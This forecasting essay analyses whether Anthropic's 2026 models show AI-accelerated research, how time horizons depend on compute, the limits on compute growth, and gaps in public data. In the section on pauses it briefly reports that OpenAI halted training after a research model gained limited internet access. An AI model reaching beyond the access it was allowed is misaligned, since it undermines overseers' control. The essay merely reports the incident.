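Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier Claude models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, its training compute would also be about five times as large, and more if the text grew too. A leak described a new tier of models, called Capybara, that was larger and more capable than Opus, previously Anthropic's best. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, reports that Greenblatt guessed Mythos's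 training compute at about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips.

The price is weak evidence, because it soon fell. Data Science Dojo notes that Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5, appeared in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, only double the price of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40 for the November version. Anthropic may have made the later models smaller, found cheaper ways to run them, or charged a premium for the first one.

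Even a training run of 10^27 FLOP would not have been unusually large for the industry. If the largest run grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026. For Anthropic, a 10^27 FLOP run would have been a big step, nearly seven times the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Nesov's lower working figure for Fable 5, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would be only twice that estimate. All of these figures are far above Cannell's estimate of the brain's lifetime computation.

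### A jump on one index and the trend on another

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which uses the same method but draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the break falls.

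The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6. In the second case, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break, so the 4.3-fold increase reflects a single result rather than a trend. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. A simpler comparison, published with Opus 4.7 later in April, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

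Mythos Preview looked roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public ECI. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to that scale and got about 161, though the conversion is approximate and Todd had heard that 161 was probably slightly too high. GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same month, scored 161.7, so a score near 161 did not put Anthropic ahead of its competitors.

Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics matters more at the top of Epoch AI's index. A reader replied that Naam's chart used Anthropic's own data, so the two charts were not independent measurements. The difference then comes mostly from which models are compared. Anthropic's line includes only Claude models, which had been behind their rivals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025,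 while Opus 4.6 was at about 153 on Anthropic's scale in February, though the scales do not match exactly. The public trend follows the best model from any developer, so a jump that brings Anthropic level with its rivals looks like normal progress on that trend.

METR's time horizons give a third view. These are its estimates for models released shortly before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
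|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

From the AECI score, Todd expected Mythos to have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated 87 hours. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its tests could not confirm either figure. The 80% horizon is more useful here, and Todd expected it to be about six hours. Todd (2026) later reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the longest 80% horizon reached three hours in April. If Mythos set that record, it made four or five months of progress in two, assuming the recent pace of one doubling every three to four months. That is above trend, but three hours is only half of what Todd had expected.

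### Three explanations and their predictions

The blogger nostalgebraist, an earlier critic of Bio Anchors, proposed that training compute explains nearly all of the jump. Anthropic had published graphs showing sharp rises in measures of its engineers' output and Claude's coding success when Mythos arrived, and presented them as signs that AI was speeding up AI development. nostalgebraist saw a step between two plateaus, and bet that Mythos was simply a much larger model. Writing ten times as much code does not make data centres open sooner. One reply was that better code can substitute for compute by getting more work out of each chip, unless researchers are short of compute for experiments.

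The size of the jump fits this explanation. At the Llama models' rate of about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase, five times as much compute would add

$$9 \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 6.3\ \text{points}$$

which is close to the 5.8 that Anthropic measured. If the run was only twice as large as earlier ones, scale would explain less than half of the jump.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company behind the frontier can improve faster than the leaders for a while, particularly if others have already shown what works. Todd thought catching up, chance or an unusual increase in compute was a more likely explanation than faster research.

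The remaining possibility is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving models faster. Anthropic rejected this explanation for Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions, and found that each contribution was smaller than it first appeared or of a different kind.

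| Explanation | Prediction for later models |
|---|---|
| One-time gain from a larger run | Progress returns to the old rate from a higher level, until the next much larger run |
| Anthropic catching up | Progress slows to the industry's rate once Anthropic draws level |
| AI speeding up research | New models rise further and further above the old trend |

### The later models

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. This is consistent with the jump coming from a larger model, but it is little evidence about whether research sped up, because Mythos had hardly any time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

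Mythos 5, from June, was a better test. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in two months is close to the 2.7 that the old slope predicts. The steeper slopes of 28.8 and 67.4 points a year would have put Mythos 5 at about 164 and 170.5. The 95% interval for its score ends at 165.4, so the result is strong evidence against the slope of 67.4 but only weak evidence against the slope of 28.8.

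Other tests gave similar results. In one, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 31× speed-up, Mythos Preview 61× and Mythos 5 70×. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and judged the model roughly on trend. Anthropic concluded that its old trend had shifted upwards once and then continued at the same rate, much as nostalgebraist's explanation would predict.

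The pattern did not last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, still described the model's contribution to internal research as in line with current trends. But METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, partly because it did well at training a small model on a limited budget. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best score rose from 162.5 for Fable 5 in June to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, or about 27 points a year, almost twice the 14 that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, but 174 is also six or seven points above Epoch AI's trend line.

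Fable 5.2's record score cannot be explained by catching up with other models, since no earlier model had scored higher. A larger training run is also an unlikely cause, because Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5 and produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the whole period from October 2025. METR estimates that the AECI has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

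A single jump could produce part of this acceleration. If the index had kept rising 13.6 points a year and gained 5.8 points once, it would have risen 19.4 points in a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Rising at 1.9 times the old rate would require almost 26 points. The Mythos jump would then account for about half of the extra progress, though at the lower end of METR's interval, other causes would explain little of it.

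*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data on training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration. This is the best evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation for the year as a whole. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Scale could therefore have produced the jump in April while AI assistance produced most of the later gains.

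How much AI can speed up progress depends on how far research is limited by people rather than by compute. Suppose the rate of progress is

$$\text{rate} = u^{\varepsilon}$$

where *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' productivity and ε measures how strongly progress responds. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put *u* at around 4 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times that, which implies an ε of 0.19. At that value, a productivity gain of 4× speeds up progress by only 1.3×. Greenblatt thinks 4× would speed up progress by 1.75×, which implies an ε of 0.4, and then a gain of between five and six times would be enough to double it. So two plausible estimates of ε differ by a factor of about seven on how productive researchers must become.

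The value of *u* is just as uncertain. Todd doubted that the true gain from Mythos Preview was as large as 4×, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt was also sceptical and estimated about 1.6×. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this increase implies a productivity gain above 2× in every standard economic model, provided that each line of code is as useful as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed. With *u* at 2, progress speeds up by only 1.1× to 1.3×, so Kwa's minimum would not explain METR's estimate either.

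Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

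If AI is responsible for Anthropic's gains, forecasts that use a fixed rate of algorithmic progress will predict too late a date, because the rate rises as models improve. Davidson's feedback loop was meant to capture this effect. If the gains came mostly from one larger training run, the next comparable jump will have to wait for another such run.

### Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 4 Argon

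Google DeepMind explained its own above-trend model differently. Decrypt reported in October that the company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon was above that trend. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, and it credited Argon's result to more compute and greater organisational investment.

This supports the assumption that more compute still brings more capability, and it comes from people who know how much compute they used. But their explanation combines compute with organisational changes, so it does not show how much a given increase in compute improved capability. It also seems to conflict with Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that AI's help was a major factor in recent gains, which The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).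 Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work but other limits, such as compute for experiments, keep the overall rate of progress steady. The company's view may also have changed in a month.

### Forecasts for 2026 that were too slow

In March 2025, Todd estimated what AI would look like by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In October 2026, Todd judged that about three of these estimates were on track and three or four had been too slow. Todd and others also made formal predictions for a forecasting panel in August 2025.

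| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
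| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

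Todd names two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misread low test scores. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a gain in capability that raises a score from 2% to 4% also raises a score of 10% on an equally steep test to about 18%, not 12%.

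These results bear mainly on the second assumption, about how much capability more compute brings. The largest known training runs did not grow faster than forecasters expected, and OpenAI's probably grew more slowly. Forecasters underestimated progress because models gained more capability for each increase in training compute than the older trend implied. Better algorithms and heavier use of reinforcement learning probably explain much of this, so the results also bear on the third assumption.

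Not every forecast was wrong in this way. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

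## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute growth would make forecasts too early, whereas most of the errors described so far made them too late. A forecast that extrapolates recent progress assumes that developers can keep multiplying their compute every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that slower growth would delay one milestone in METR's time horizons by seven years.

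### Why horizons would follow compute

Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second describes how quickly algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input.

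Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Each *g* is a growth rate measured in logarithms, so halving growth of 4× a year gives 2× a year. The growth of the horizon is then γ(*g_C* + *g_A*), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

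$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which is possible in this model only if γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The claim that one of the two quantities causes the other comes from the equations, mainly the second, in which experiment compute is the only thing that improves algorithms. The steady growth of both quantities is not enough to show causation, because staff numbers and revenue also grew exponentially, and a chart of either would have looked much the same.

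### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

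The 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the largest. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, the shared slope explained 95%. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

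A curve that flattens at the top fit even better, at 97%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and the better fit suggests some flattening. Both families also predate reasoning models, so the test provides little evidence about compute spent on reinforcement learning.

### A delay of seven years

The model's dates depend on a projected path for OpenAI's research compute. The path is based on estimates for 2018 to 2025 and then on the company's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. After 2030, growth stays at its 2029 to 2030 rate. Compute on this path grows at roughly the old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

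A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer because 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons, so a model has further to go when the slowdown begins. If horizon growth falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate, a milestone that the old trend would have reached *n* years after the slowdown is late by

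$$\text{delay} = \left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right) n$$

With *f* at one third, a milestone originally forecast for one year after the slowdown begins arrives two years late, and a milestone forecast for three and a half years after it begins arrives seven years late. Diminishing returns would add to the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues used the flattening curve, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

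These dates already look too late, because they rest on the old trend of doubling every seven months, and horizons have recently doubled about every four. At that pace, the 50% horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to one working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. The longest 80% horizon, which was three hours in April, would reach the same length in spring 2028. Both dates come before the projected slowdown could have much effect.

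The faster pace is also a problem for the model. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, and one that doubles every four months grows 8×. If horizons simply followed compute, compute growth should have risen by a similar amount, but OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the arrival of reasoning methods caused a jump in *A*, which a smooth equation cannot represent.

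### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only singularity, another name for the software intelligence explosion that Davidson studies. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so omitting researchers seems to matter little.

But that calculation assumes that research labour keeps growing 1.6× a year, as OpenAI's staff has. If AI systems do research, effective labour could grow much faster. By the appendix's figures, research labour would have to grow 6.7× a year to offset a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2×.

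Whether that is plausible depends on how much AI helps today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, and that the excess over 1× doubles every five months. Coding productivity would then rise from 2× to 6.3× in a year. With staff growing too, coding labour would grow 5× in the first year and more than 7× in the second, about enough to make up for the lost compute. The top of the range METR measured was 1.2×, in a study it thinks was biased downwards. If that is the present gain, coding labour would grow only 2.7× in the first year. Coding is also only part of research, so the higher estimate overstates the effect.

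The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes both research done by AI and slower growth in compute and staff in later years. It first extends the trend in METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then simulates how fast AI, once coding is automated, improves at "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments.

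In 38% of the simulations using forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. With median parameters, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so progress without extra compute would gradually slow. The median case is therefore consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' claim that software cannot sustain the acceleration by itself, but the slowing starts only after AI has taken over the research.

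Slower growth in compute and staff delayed the model's date for a somewhat stronger milestone by about one year, compared with the group's earlier model. This is much less than the other study's seven years, though the two studies assume different slowdowns and forecast different things. The effect is larger for people who expect automation late. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of mid-2032 but a 90th percentile of 2085. AI Futures Project says these distributions have such long tails partly because compute and labour grow more slowly in later years.

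Later updates moved the dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than expected. In the summer the group added two other methods, based on coding productivity and company revenue, and for Kokotajlo all three gave nearly the same date. The group had not updated its compute projections since December, so these revisions are not evidence of a change in the likelihood of a slowdown.

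In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. If the software half did not depend on compute, halving compute growth would reduce progress by only a quarter. The actual reduction is probably between a quarter and a half while people still do most of the research. METR's finding that faster compute growth does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that the reduction is already moving away from a half.

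### How close the limits are

Longer training runs will be the first source of growth to run out. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and will reach its useful limit, about nine months, around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a logarithmic rate *r*, a run of length *L* that must end by a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to

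$$L\,e^{-rL}$$

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. With chips improving 1.35× a year per dollar and algorithms 3×, *r* is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, the best length is under five months, and some developers may already have reached it. Without longer runs, growth of 5× a year falls to 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster.

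Chip supply has so far allowed the leading companies to increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also relied on a temporary rise in share, projecting that global compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share 1.5× a year.

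More recent figures show no general slowdown at the leading companies. *AI scaling* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

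Construction is a slower constraint. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Companies can rent a few chips immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build, a large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also prefer to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. Epoch AI expected these delays to postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The forecast assumed OpenAI's spending would grow 2.2× a year, which has since turned out to be too low, and xAI has built a large site in 122 days.

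Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but its June 2026 list of planned sites shows slower growth. The list has a site equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026 and nothing larger until one equivalent to 2 million in October 2027. The record reaches 3.7 million by January 2028, growth of about 2.2× a year since July 2026, compared with 3.3× before. Developers could still announce other sites or spread a training run over several. Electricity supply looks adequate in the short term, as OpenAI went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and internally forecasts more than ten in 2027.

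Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a programme announced when the company had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue. Most of the debt depends on larger companies. Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without that protection demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on compute.

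The Information's report on a panel of cloud-company executives calls capital the main bottleneck and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The executives run companies that constantly need to raise money, so their view may not apply to the largest firms. But even those firms have less money to spare than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

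### Nesov's projection and the spending plans

Vladimir Nesov has combined several of these limits in a projection of the largest pre-training runs to 2031. He starts from the power that one leading company could devote to pre-training, assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak speed, and allows for 200 trillion tokens of unique training data.

| Year | Power for pre-training | Compute (FLOP) | Growth in a year | Data needed, relative to supply |
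|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 | – | 0.8× |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6× | 1.75× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3× | 4.5× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 | 4× | 8.5× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10^29 | 1.25× | 10× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2× | 15× |

Compute is projected to grow about 3.9× a year from 2026 to 2028 and about 2.2× a year from 2028 to 2031. The 2026 figure is what the hardware would allow, and actual runs may have been smaller. If the 2026 run took only 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5, compute would have to grow about 8× a year to reach the 2028 figure, so the early part of the projection is much less certain than it looks in the table.

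Developers run short of data from 2027. Nesov expects them to respond partly by repeating text and partly by making models larger than they otherwise would, so that the 2031 model trains on its data almost four times. Repetition makes the compute less effective. Nesov roughly estimates that a more efficient model design would turn the 15-fold increase in compute between 2026 and 2028 into a 30-fold increase in effective compute if text were plentiful, but perhaps only a 20-fold increase with the shortage. Synthetic data or better use of each example could ease the problem.

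In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth fell from 3.9× to 2.2× a year, the time horizon would take 1.7 times as long to double. A four-month doubling time would become about seven months, as it was until 2025. This assumes that growth in total research compute slows as much as growth in pre-training compute.

The spending plans for 2026 fit the faster part of the projection only if the leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's chips. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, that is 1.8 times what the four spent in 2025. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.35× a year, it would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power, well below Nesov's 3.9×.

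Even the slower growth after 2028 would be very expensive. In Nesov's scenario, a leading company grows from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 40 at the end of 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, two such companies would together need about $1 trillion a year. Bogaart and colleagues projected in June that all the largest cloud companies together would spend a little over $1 trillion in 2027. Keeping growth at 4× a year once the leading companies have absorbed the available chips would require more than doubling capital spending every year. Even doubling it each year would raise it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

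### Pauses and local votes

People can also slow compute growth deliberately. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

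Pauses this short barely affect a forecast. Even if OpenAI never made up the lost time, the two pauses together would delay its progress by less than four weeks, and other developers were free to continue. A lasting rule that reduced compute growth would matter far more because its effect would accumulate every year. OpenAI's new safety reviews and the capability limits its leaders have proposed could have such an effect if they regularly held back training. So far, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which delays public access to models more than their development inside the company.

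Public opposition could slow compute growth by delaying data centre construction. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the objections. Companies can move a project to another town or country, but finding a new site with enough power takes time. The votes will probably lengthen lead times somewhat, and could slow growth noticeably if whole states adopt similar restrictions.

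Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have described what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore exclude the possibility of a government halting large training runs. If that happened and the Automated Coder did not appear in 2028, its absence would not be evidence against the model.

### Telling a slowdown from a broken link

A slowdown delays training runs of a given size but doesn't change what they can do. On Nesov's path, training runs reach the 10^30 FLOP threshold from the worked example in about 2033 instead of spring 2030. The absence of AGI in 2031 would then not be evidence against the threshold, because no run would have reached it. To test the link between compute and capability, forecasters have to plot capability against compute instead of time.

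The forecasts also need to include compute for both experiments and training, as Whitfill and colleagues' equations do. Otherwise, Anthropic's 2026 models with small final runs would seem to show progress without compute.

Slower algorithmic progress could make the link look broken even if it still holds. With the appendix's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year also reduces algorithmic progress from 3.7× to 1.9×. Scale-dependent algorithms would have a similar effect. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress at 3.7× would expect horizon growth to fall by about a quarter, but it would fall by half. The forecaster could easily conclude that models were gaining less from each increase in compute, even though γ had not changed.

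A shortage of data is harder to classify, because compute could keep growing while each tenfold increase brought a smaller improvement. The forecast's second assumption would fail, but the cause would be a lack of text rather than a limit to what scale can do. Developers could check by training smaller models, for which there is still enough fresh text. If those models kept improving along the earlier trend while the largest ones fell below it, a data shortage would be the likely cause.

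## Missing data and disputed measures in 2026

Forecasters need figures for both training compute and capability from the same models to distinguish a slowdown in compute growth from a breakdown in the relationship between compute and capability. Outsiders usually have only one of these figures for the newest models, so a forecast can become untestable before any evidence refutes it.

### Seven models with both figures

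Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, found them inadequate for the task, and instead audited them in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 have open weights, which anyone can download.

| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 7 closed | 1 closed, 35 open |
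| No compute estimate | 19 closed | None |

Only the seven models in the first cell can be used to test whether horizons follow compute. No closed model from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate.

A line fitted to seven models is hard to interpret because the later models had better algorithms and data as well as more compute. A regression that tried to separate the effects of compute, release date and reasoning methods would have to estimate four coefficients, including the intercept, from those seven models.

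Forecasters can't assume that models with undisclosed training compute resemble the others. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes, so the missing data are mostly for frontier models. Estimates of the missing values can be far off. For example, applying a year of 5× growth to the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 gives 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a Claude model of May 2026. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so this estimate would be more than 7.5 times too high for most of them. Such overestimates would make compute appear to produce less capability than it did.

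Costa chose the 62 models partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis, and listed four known omissions, so the percentages describe this sample, not the whole industry. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only 26 models have a METR horizon, exactly half of 52, so the audit apparently counts each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%, but the results would still depend heavily on one set of tasks, and any error in those tasks would affect all of METR's results together.

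Some of the missing data would be easy to add. Whitfill and colleagues ran Llama models on METR's tasks themselves, and others could do the same with newer open models, whose compute is better known. Using the ECI instead of time horizons would also add many models. But the compute figures for the closed models of 2026 would still be missing.

### When the test changes

METR has replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measure with version 1.1. Costa compared seven models that have results on both, using

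$$\log_2 Y_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 Y_{\text{old}}$$

where *Y* is the time horizon. If β were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate alone. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version stretches the differences between models.

Suppose version 1.0 gives one model a horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, a horizon of four hours. That is two doublings, or one every six months. If version 1.1 leaves the first model at one hour, it gives the second

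$$4^{1.206} \approx 5.3\ \text{hours}$$

and the doubling time falls to five months. Extrapolated from the second model, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive in about 25 months instead of 32, although neither model has changed.

A change of this size can't explain all of the recent acceleration in time horizons. It would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months, or to 5.0 at the top of Costa's interval, but horizons have lately doubled about every four months. The estimate of β is also rough. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require testing about 31 models on both versions.

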